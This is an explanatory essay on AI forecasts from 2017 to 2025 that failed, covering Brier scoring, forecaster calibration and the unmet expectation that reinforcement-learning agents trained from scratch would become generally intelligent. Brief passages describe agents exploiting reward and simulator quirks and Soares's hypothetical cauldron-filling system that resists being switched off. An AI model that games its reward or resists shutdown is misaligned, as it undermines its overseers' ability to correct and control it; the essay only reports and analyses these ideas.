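# Forecasts of AI progress that failed, 2017 to 2025

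## What makes a forecast about AI wrong

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction, which others can later check, about what AI systems will be able to do or what people will do with them. Researchers, executives and amateur forecasters made many such forecasts between 2017 and 2025. Many were wrong, with some predicting too much progress and others too little.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that people should stop training radiologists. According to *Is the Singularity Near?*, he said deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Almost a decade later the economist Joshua Gans, who had been in the audience, wrote that radiologists were thriving. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked participants when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical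 Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Generalists with strong forecasting records had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

Hinton expected too much of AI, while the tournament's participants expected too little. Hinton's forecast is easier to judge because he named a deadline and it passed. The participants gave the event a small probability, which still allowed for it to happen, so it is harder to say whether they were wrong and by how much.

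### Dates, methods and probabilities

Forecasts about AI come in four kinds, and each kind can be wrong in a different way: a date for a capability, a date for deployment, a claim about what a method will lead to, and a probability.

A capability forecast is a prediction of when an AI system will be able to do something in a test or demonstration. The test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, such as a few thousand exam questions, that developers use to compare their systems. The forecast is wrong if no system has reached the score by the predicted date, or if one reached it years earlier, though people forgive the second error more readily. Many forecasters give a median date, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Half of a good forecaster's median dates should turn out too early and half too late, so a single one that is off by three years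 is very weak evidence of poor forecasting.

Even a precise forecast of AI capability can be wrong for reasons unrelated to capability. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon (2021) reviewed the AI questions on Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of thousands of users. On some questions, the score being forecast had stayed flat because, as far as Dillon could tell, nobody had tried to raise it. On another, a system had met the technical specification, but the question also required its makers to submit the result to a journal, and they had not.

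A deployment forecast predicts that people will regularly use a system in work or daily life by a given date. It fails if people still do the job the old way by then, however well the systems score in tests. Deployment depends on cost, law, liability and the parts of a job that no benchmark covers, so a forecaster can be right about a capability and badly wrong about its use. Hinton's remark conflated the two. The phrase "better than radiologists" is about capability, but the advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if hospitals stop needing them once AI reaches that level.

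Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Training means adjusting those values, and the arguments of the period were about how to do it. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for example by playing a game, receives a reward when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of existing data, usually text, before any training for particular tasks. A large language model is a model pretrained on text, so it predicts the next word or word fragment. Scaling means improving a model with more computation, data and parameters instead of a new method.

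A forecast that a method will lead to general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do, cannot be proved wrong unless it includes a date, because its defenders can always answer "not yet". A single success can disprove a forecast that the method never will, but only if both sides have agreed on what general intelligence is and on what still counts as the method. The second is harder to agree on than one might expect, because developers now put language models through a good deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. If such a model succeeds, one person can say that language models achieved general intelligence and another can say that pretraining alone did not, and neither has to admit being wrong.

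Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest extracting the part of a sweeping claim that someone could check. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a sentence built so that the system cannot prove it). They replace this with a weaker claim that can be checked, which is that self-reference will cause difficulties for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with them. They also warn against cheating at this step by inflating an opponent's claim or shrinking one's own. With language models, the checkable part is usually a specific task that a critic said they would never manage.

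Armstrong and Sotala would call many of the optimistic claims about methods "plans", meaning conditional forecasts of the form "if someone does this, it will work". Such a forecast can be tested only if someone meets the condition, so if researchers drop the method first, its supporters can go on believing the forecast.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them should happen, so a single one happening doesn't show that her forecast was wrong. We can instead check whether her whole set of forecasts is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

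If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that is some evidence against her forecast. A rival who gave it 50% put five times as much probability on what happened, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by five to one. If she had said 1%, the odds would be fifty to one. When an event happens, a 1% forecast of it is therefore much closer to a plain error than a 10% forecast.

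To score many forecasts at once, people mostly use a rule from meteorology, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form, for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

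A forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance. If one comes true, it contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the other nine contribute 0.01 each, for an average Brier score of 0.09, which is good. If three come true, the sum is 3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01 = 2.50 and the average is 0.25, the same score she would have received by answering 50% to everything.

Under this scoring rule, forecasters who exaggerate their confidence should expect a worse score. Brier remarks that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster believes 70% and says so, she should expect an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she announces 100% instead, she should expect 0.30.

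Calibration alone isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell wet days from dry ones, and would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095 because they put higher probabilities on the days it rained.

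People disagree about what counts as a good score for forecasts about AI. In 2023 Metaculus calculated a score of 0.207 for its users' pooled forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average. Critics had called the record "near chance", based on a subset of the questions on which the forecasts scored 0.237. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will, on average, score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. It also simulated the 64 questions assuming perfectly calibrated forecasts, and nearly a quarter of the runs scored worse than 0.207. Metaculus staff were assessing their own site's forecasts, but their argument holds up.

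People have judged nearly identical Brier scores differently. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Miles Brundage (2018) scored his own forecasts at 0.22 and called that slightly better than chance but not great. Patrick Levermore (2023) calculated a score of 0.21 for the median answers in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and concluded that they had done a fairly good job. A Brier score means little without some idea of how hard the questions were, and the clearest comparison is with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

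### Several misses with one cause

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of four AI milestones and all four happen. If the milestones are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, so her probabilities were almost certainly bad. But if all four depend on one thing, such as whether language models improve quickly over the next three years, they tend to happen together or not at all, and the chance of all four is closer to one in ten. Counting four misses would then count one surprise four times.

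Questions about AI progress are far from independent. One new model can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in a month, and a chip shortage can slow progress on all of them. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions about whether a development would occur by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a count that low would have a probability of about 2.5%. Dillon did not think they were, so he called the result weak evidence that users expected too much progress.

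A calculation supports his point. If the 41 questions were independent, the standard deviation of the count at those probabilities would be about 3, and the shortfall of 6.5 would be more than two standard deviations. If each pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 times as large. The standard deviation would then be about 6.5, so the shortfall would be only about one standard deviation.

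A cluster of misses is still evidence that the forecasters misjudged something the questions had in common. One such factor, the pace of progress in language models, may matter more than any of the milestones.

### Judging the record

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by criteria fixed in advance, whether it came true. Much of what people have predicted about AI is never resolved. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. He reported that he could learn little from them because they were often worded too loosely to judge, rarely included probabilities, and in most cases had no simple baseline for comparison. Brundage wrote his 2017 forecasts with scoring in mind but still had trouble scoring some of them. One concerned "impressive" progress, and in others he had forgotten to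 specify how to evaluate results on Atari games, so he asked specialists to help him judge.

Formal questions can go unresolved too. The person who wrote many overdue AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks. Eighteen months later, Dillon added a note that this had not happened. All this is unfair to people who commit to a number and a date, because they accumulate visible errors while people who predict "major disruption" do not.

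The forecasts that get checked are a skewed sample, because a question about a distant event can only have resolved by now if the event came early. Dillon found that six of the seven Metaculus date questions that had resolved did so earlier than users predicted. When he looked at all 41 date questions, resolved or not, progress looked slightly slower than users had predicted. They had given five of the questions at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and two of those had.

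People also remember forecasts selectively. They retell a famous scientist's confident but wrong forecast for years, but are less likely to repeat Levermore's finding that the surveyed researchers had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and ten had occurred. Earlier forecasts were remembered selectively too. The well-known early promises of human-level AI were premature, but a 1970s survey by the British researcher Donald Michie, covering roughly ten times as many people, suggests that most computer scientists of the day did not expect it by 2014. A list of failed forecasts cannot provide a failure rate because it omits the forecasts that succeeded.

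Scholars who do have a denominator can make other mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which two other researchers had collected from the literature, and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala thought the column recorded whether the person was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority, and people such as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction. Armstrong then re-sorted the data by profession and did find differences. Of the predictions from researchers working specifically on general intelligence, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, against 27%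 of those from other AI researchers. He cautioned that the data were very sparse.

Another part of Armstrong and Sotala's paper has held up better. They point out that experts do well at tasks that give quick feedback. Brier's colleagues learned within hours whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may get no feedback in their entire career.

Hindsight can also make an outcome seem more or less inevitable. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reported this effect in experiments with people who had been told how an event turned out. People's memories of their own forecasts shift too. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trip to China, and afterwards asked them to recall their predictions. According to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016), participants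 who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered having thought it likely.

It is risky to rely on anyone's memory of what "everyone" believed about AI in 2018 or 2020, and documents from the time have gaps too. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online dispute over the foundation Open Philanthropy's past views on AI timelines, one participant recalls a confidential talk in 2018. The speakers, whom he describes as close to the foundation, wanted to take short timelines seriously. They asked the audience to keep that private because they feared other actors would conclude that AI was important to get involved in and overlook the risks.

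## 2016 to 2021: the expectation that agents trained from scratch would become generally intelligent

Between 2016 and 2021, the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI built a series of agents that learned to play difficult games mostly by trial and error. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment, usually a game or a simulation, and acts in it. A tabula rasa ("blank slate") agent starts with no human examples and learns only from its own experience.

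Some researchers at both laboratories thought such agents would become generally intelligent if given rich enough environments, but they didn't. The first systems that could handle a wide range of tasks were large language models, which are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers later returned to reinforcement learning as a second stage in training these models.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

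In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its neural networks had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that trained without human games.

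AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For any board position, the network produces a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, which estimates who will win. Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. Training repeats four steps.

1. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 possible continuations. At each branch it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has already reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
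2. The program turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from those. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. The training program adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the error l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².
4. The updated network guides the next batch of games.

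The bonus U stops the search from trying only the move that the network rates as most probable. If the network gives a move 40% and the search has tried it nine times, P / (1 + N) is 0.04. For an untried move at 10% it is 0.1, so the search tries that move next unless the first has had clearly better results. In the error formula, the first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when the network gave low probabilities to the moves that the search tried most often. The third keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorise its games.

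The loop works because the search finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network then learns to guess those moves first, so the next search starts from better guesses. In the final tests, the network was rated 3,055 playing alone and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games, which was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in a commentary that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise" (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

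The 100–0 score exaggerates how much AlphaGo Zero gained by learning without human data. Silver and colleagues found that two improvements to the network's design, both missing from the older program, were worth roughly 600 rating points each. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it shared the new algorithm and design but also used human data. AlphaGo Zero still beat it clearly, 89–11, after a longer training run of 40 days.

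Two months later DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that the new program, AlphaZero, overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program in under two.

The word "general" in that title describes the algorithm. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random parameters. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Each copy also had perfect knowledge of the rules, which its search used to work out what would follow from any move. DeepMind had therefore shown that one algorithm could produce several specialized agents, but it was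 still an open question whether anyone could produce a single agent with general skills.

### The case for richer environments

OpenAI had proposed a route to such an agent a year earlier. In April 2016 it released Gym, a toolkit that gave researchers a standard way to connect learning programs to games. In December it released Universe, which let an agent use a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse.

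In its announcement, *Universe* (2016), OpenAI argued that existing agents needed tens of millions of trials on every task because they carried over no experience from earlier ones. An agent trained on a wide range of tasks could build up knowledge of the world and ways of solving problems, then reuse them. OpenAI wrote that an agent that could use its experience in Universe to master unfamiliar environments quickly "would be a major step towards general intelligence". The first release had a thousand environments, including Atari games, simple browser games, and a set of 80 small web tasks called Mini World of Bits. The easiest web task was to click a particular button, and one of the hardest was to reply to a contact in a simulated email program.

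In MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that Universe's main product would be general-purpose algorithms that people could apply to robotics, language "and whatever else". His co-founder Greg Brockman argued that if the tasks were diverse enough, an agent that did well on all of them "has to have learned something general". Jack Clark, in his newsletter *Import AI* (2016), took OpenAI's effort on Universe as a sign that the strategic contest in AI had shifted from fixed datasets to environments and computation.

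OpenAI's largest project of this kind was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five fight over a map that each team can only partly see, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system made about 20,000 decisions per game, whereas a game of Go takes about 150 moves. The system learned through self-play, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

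OpenAI announced in 2018 that it aimed to beat top Dota 2 professionals at that August's world championship, but said it might not succeed. It lost there, then beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI attributed the difference to eight times as much training computation. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* quotes the team as saying that reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations".

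OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, but its developers supplied a good deal of human knowledge in other ways. They used their familiarity with Dota to choose rewards for things like collecting resources, in addition to the reward for winning. The system bought items according to hand-written rules. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

OpenAI also tried to develop complex skills through a simple game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of simulated agents in a space with walls, boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the challenges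 kept getting harder without anyone designing them. Baker and colleagues wrote that this kind of competition, in open-ended physical environments, could eventually let agents acquire "an unbounded number of human-relevant skills".

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber's AI laboratory, made the broadest argument for learning everything from scratch. He contrasted two ways to build general AI. In the "manual" way, researchers invent dozens of components and someone eventually fits them together. In his alternative, an "AI-generating algorithm" learns the network's design, learns how to learn, and produces its own training environments. He preferred this mainly because learned solutions had kept replacing hand-designed ones in machine learning, and because evolution, a simple process with no designer, had already produced human intelligence. He thought his approach was more likely to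 produce general AI first, though with "high uncertainty".

DeepMind made its strongest statements in 2021. In "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents", its Open-Ended Learning Team described XLand, a simulated 3D world that could generate huge numbers of games such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The last generation of agents trained on about 700,000 different games and could make progress on games that the team had kept out of training. In the same year, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" that the pursuit of reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence. They conjectured that a powerful enough reinforcement learning agent could become generally intelligent, but they gave no date and no guarantee about how much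 experience it would need.

DeepMind didn't always train its agents from scratch. AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate a large collection of human games, then improved through self-play. It started with human games because StarCraft offers so many possible actions that an agent acting at random would hardly ever find a sensible strategy. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

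### A research bet, with critics

Documents from the time suggest that only part of the field believed in this route to general intelligence. Clune asked researchers to move some of their effort to his approach because nearly all of them were following the manual one. Clark presented his view about environments as a departure from the "received wisdom" that data was the crucial resource. Even OpenAI did not commit to this route alone. The credits for Universe include Alec Radford and Tom Brown, who later led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that did most to change people's minds.

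The expectation was also rarely a forecast in the strict sense. "Reward is enough" is a hypothesis about what could produce intelligence, and OpenAI said in its announcement what a successful agent would mean if someone built one. Both are conditional claims, or "plans" in Armstrong and Sotala's sense. Clune's claim comes closest to a checkable forecast, because he said which route would probably reach general intelligence first. The expectation as a whole is best described as a research bet, which two rich laboratories backed with a lot of money and talent.

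Critics objected from the beginning. Emma Brunskill, a specialist in reinforcement learning, told MIT Technology Review that Universe was exciting but she doubted it would lead to full general AI. Agents that learn by trial and error make many mistakes, and in education or health care those mistakes would harm people. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," she said.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a more basic objection in a lecture in December 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said, then unsupervised learning (learning to predict unlabelled data) is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He based this ranking on how much information each method provides. A reinforcement learning agent occasionally receives a single number as its reward, while a system that predicts the next frame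 of a video can compare its prediction with millions of pixels.

LeCun's argument helps explain why board games were such a favourable case. A game of Go gives only one result, at the end, but AlphaGo Zero's search also gave the network something to learn from at every move. The search could do that because the program had the exact rules of the game. An agent learning to run an office or book a flight has no equivalent set of rules, so it has to rely much more on occasional rewards.

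In "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that these agents were not blank slates, because DeepMind had built in a great deal, including the search method and a type of network suited to the game. He had a point, because Silver and colleagues themselves list the rules, the grid structure of the board and the typical number of legal moves among the things they supplied. Marcus concluded that AI needs more innate structure. His criticism of learning from scratch has held up better than this proposal, because later models mostly got what such agents lacked by learning from text.

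Alex Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning for robots at Google, criticized deep reinforcement learning on practical grounds in his essay "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet" (2018). He noted that one of the best Atari-playing methods of the time needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach typical human performance on games that most people pick up in minutes. He also described agents that found absurd ways to earn reward, and otherwise identical training runs that succeeded or failed depending on the random numbers they started with. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he estimated he was right at least 70% of the time. Irpan still expected the method to improve.

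### Why the bet failed

The agents' skills mostly stayed in the environments where they had learned them. OpenAI had hoped that wide experience would fix this, and Baker and colleagues tested a small version of the idea by training agents that had played hide-and-seek on new tasks in the same simulated world, such as navigation and construction. On several tasks these agents learned faster or ended up better than agents trained from scratch, but the differences were "not drastic". Hundreds of millions of rounds gave only a modest head start on tasks with the same boxes, ramps and physics, so there was little reason to expect such training to help much with a task as different as email.

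XLand is the best evidence for this expectation, because its agents could handle games they had never seen. But those games took place in the same kind of world, with the same kinds of objects and the same controls. This generalisation was an advance on AlphaZero, but a person who learns XLand can also learn unrelated skills, such as cooking.

Nothing in the training pushes an agent to learn more widely than its environment requires. An agent earns just as much reward for a trick that works only because of a quirk in the simulator. In hide-and-seek, after 380 million rounds, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the game to run out of new strategies before then. The surfing was an impressive discovery, but it worked only because this particular simulator let agents push themselves along even when their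 feet weren't on the ground.

Useful environments were also hard to build. Of the 1,000 browser games in the first release of Universe, only 100 had a reward that an agent could learn from. Most games keep their score in a form that other programs can't easily read, so OpenAI had to train a separate neural network to read it off the screen. Websites were harder still because an agent practising on a real airline's site would make lots of bookings, so OpenAI used recordings of the sites instead. It later retired Universe in favour of Retro, a collection of old console games that covered only a small part of what a person can do on a computer.

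Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game while OpenAI Five was in training, and OpenAI kept changing its own code. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive, so Berner and colleagues developed a method they called surgery, which altered the network while preserving its skills. They used it more than twenty times in ten months. It worked well, but keeping the agent up to date with a single game took a team of engineers.

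The agents also needed far more experience than any person could get. The table shows how long someone playing ten games a day would take to play as many games as the agents did.

| Agent | Experience | Time at ten games a day |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 4.9 million games of Go | about 1,300 years |
| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess | about 12,000 years |
| Hide-and-seek agents, up to box surfing | 380 million rounds | about 104,000 years |
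| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years of continuous Dota 2 | about 144,000 years |

Computers got through all this in days or months because they could run many games at once, often faster than real time. Nobody can do that with a classroom or a hospital, and a website can't run a thousand times faster than usual unless someone first builds a copy of it.

More experience doesn't help an agent that never earns a reward. Suppose a web task takes ten correct clicks in a row, with 100 places to click each time and a reward only at the end. An agent clicking at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which would take about three million years at a million attempts a second. If the agent already has some idea of what buttons and forms are for, and gets each click right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one side wins every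 game, however badly both play.

OpenAI had run into the problem in Universe's first release. On some browser tasks, trial and error failed because the agent couldn't find the reward, so the team got them working by having the agent copy human demonstrations. In the announcement, OpenAI recommended demonstrations as a way to give agents sensible behaviour before reinforcement learning began. The remedy was therefore visible on the first day, although it still required people to demonstrate one task at a time.

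### The knowledge that was missing

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an influential explanation of the failure in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into three parts: the algorithm, the environment, and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers had spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI's early plan was to work on environments, by turning the internet and the computer into games and then solving them. OpenAI made great progress on Dota and robotic hands but never came close to solving web navigation or computer use. Yao argues that the missing part was the priors, which came from pretraining on language, a method unrelated to reinforcement learning.

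The web task shows why text helps so much. People have written at length about what a "Submit" button does, why a locked box might contain something useful, and what to try when a plan fails. A model that learns to predict this text picks up a lot of that knowledge, so it can start with reasonable guesses when it has to act.

But Yao's own experience suggests that pretraining wasn't enough. In 2019 he further trained GPT-2 to play text adventure games. It still needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to get better at a single game, and what it learned didn't carry over to others. His lecture slides, *Language Agents*, list the same two faults for trial-and-error agents in general. He thinks the missing ingredient was reasoning. A person in a dungeon can think "this is dangerous, so I need a weapon, and there may be one in a locked box" before acting. A language model that can write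 out thoughts like these before it acts can apply general knowledge to a game it has never seen.

In classical reinforcement learning, letting an agent think before it acts looks like a bad idea, because thinking earns no reward directly. Yao compares it to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars, after infinitely many empty boxes have been added. Each possible thought is an empty box, so adding them should make the choice hopeless. He argues that a pretrained model can pick out the useful thoughts because it was trained on so much human thinking, but he admits that he can't fully explain why this works.

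Yao's account fits the evidence from Universe and hide-and-seek well, though he wrote it in hindsight and it makes his own research on reasoning agents look very good. He overstates his case when he writes that nobody paid attention to priors and that essentially all reinforcement learning experiments started from scratch. The original AlphaGo and AlphaStar both started from human games, and OpenAI recommended demonstrations for Universe. Researchers knew that a head start helped, but they didn't have one that worked for almost any task. A thousand recorded games of StarCraft, for example, would not help an agent use email.

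### Would general AI be a tool or an agent?

People also predicted what general AI would be like. If it came out of reinforcement learning, it would be an agent, because it would be trained entirely by acting to get reward. Many people who worried about AI risk therefore pictured a system with a fixed goal that it pursued as far as it could. Others expected something more like a very good search engine or map, which gives answers and leaves the acting to people.

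The 2023 online discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* collects the main statements on whether general AI would be a tool or an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a general AI could be a tool and that this "ought to be our default picture". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied that it was not obvious that AI would or should develop that way. The essayist Gwern Branwen later predicted that agents would win out over tools because they would be more intelligent and more economically valuable, and wrote that all problems are reinforcement learning problems.

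Karnofsky was closer about what would come first, since ChatGPT and its early rivals only answered questions and left any action to people. By 2023, though, companies were already trying to turn language models into agents, as Gwern had expected and for the economic reasons he had given. Yao lists systems for web research and for operating a computer among the results. Neither prediction came with a date, so both men can reasonably claim some credit.

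The picture of an agent that pursues a goal literally has been less accurate so far. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the example of a system told to fill a cauldron. If its only goal is to maximize the probability that the cauldron is full, it has a reason to keep pouring and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. One participant in the 2023 discussion observed that chatbots don't behave like this with everyday requests. They usually don't take "fill the cauldron" to mean "flood the room", because they learned what instructions mean from human text.

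That is good evidence against the idea that getting a capable system to understand an ordinary instruction would be extremely hard. It is much weaker evidence about what a system will do after a lot of reinforcement learning, because the chatbots of 2023 had learned mainly by imitating text. Developers have since relied much more on training for reward, the kind of training the original worry was about.

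### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

From 2024, developers applied reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale. This produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known example. If reinforcement learning is now behind many of the biggest gains in mathematics and programming, one could argue that the researchers of 2016 were right but a little early.

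The clearest test is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. Developers usually show a model worked examples of good reasoning before they start reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this step. It took a pretrained model, gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for laying out its work in the right format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer solutions and to go back and check its own steps, although nobody had shown it examples of that.

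The "Zero" in the model's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, and the comparison is partly fair because the model improved far beyond its starting point without copying human solutions during this stage. But AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas DeepSeek's model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion word fragments and could already solve about one in six of the contest problems, so it earned rewards from the beginning. The result shows that reinforcement learning can work without human demonstrations once a model has learned from a vast amount of human text. It therefore supports Yao's explanation at least as much as it supports the expectation of 2016.

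Some researchers think that pretraining on human data helps AI now but that developers will eventually have to abandon it. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) supports this view by comparing language models with Go programs. The original AlphaGo learned from human games and then from self-play, and developers now train language models in a similar way. AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger. Human examples may likewise give language models a quick start but limit them to human habits.

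They offer two pieces of evidence. They trained two agents on a small 9×9 Go board, and the one that learned purely from reward did better than the one first trained on games by strong human players. They also gave language models the full rules of obscure programming languages and asked them to write very simple programs. In one of these languages, given one example, most models managed to print a two-letter word 1% to 3% of the time. OpenAI's o1 succeeded 71% of the time, but scored only 1% at sorting five items.

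The Go experiment tests the idea in a game with exact rules and a clear winner, where it was always most likely to succeed. The programming results show that the models of 2024 had trouble applying familiar ideas in an unfamiliar notation. But o1, the model that did best, had gone through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show whether pretraining limited its performance.

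Han and colleagues also concede that reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible when a model must choose among about 40,000 word fragments at each step, as a language model does. The chance of producing a particular ten-fragment answer at random is about one in 10⁴⁶. This problem is why the original expectation failed. The researchers propose starting with artificial tasks that use a much smaller vocabulary, and moving to natural language once the model has learned to reason. This would be a new way to give an agent a head start, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace pretraining on text.

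Silver and Sutton also renewed their case in 2025 with "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which argues that models that learn from human data will run short of good new data and struggle to go beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. They accept that the agents of the 2010s never progressed from simulations with simple rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This supports their claim that experience can take a system well past its human examples, but AlphaProof did not learn from experience alone.

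In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described language models as a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say and have no real goal. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually. This is nearly the same as the earlier expectation that agents trained from scratch would become generally intelligent, and it also gives no date.

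Companies have gone back to building environments. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, two people from the start-up Prime Intellect describe a shift towards training in environments and present a hub where developers can share them. They have an obvious interest in promoting this shift. Their plan closely resembles Universe, and the main difference is that the agents have already been trained on much of the internet.

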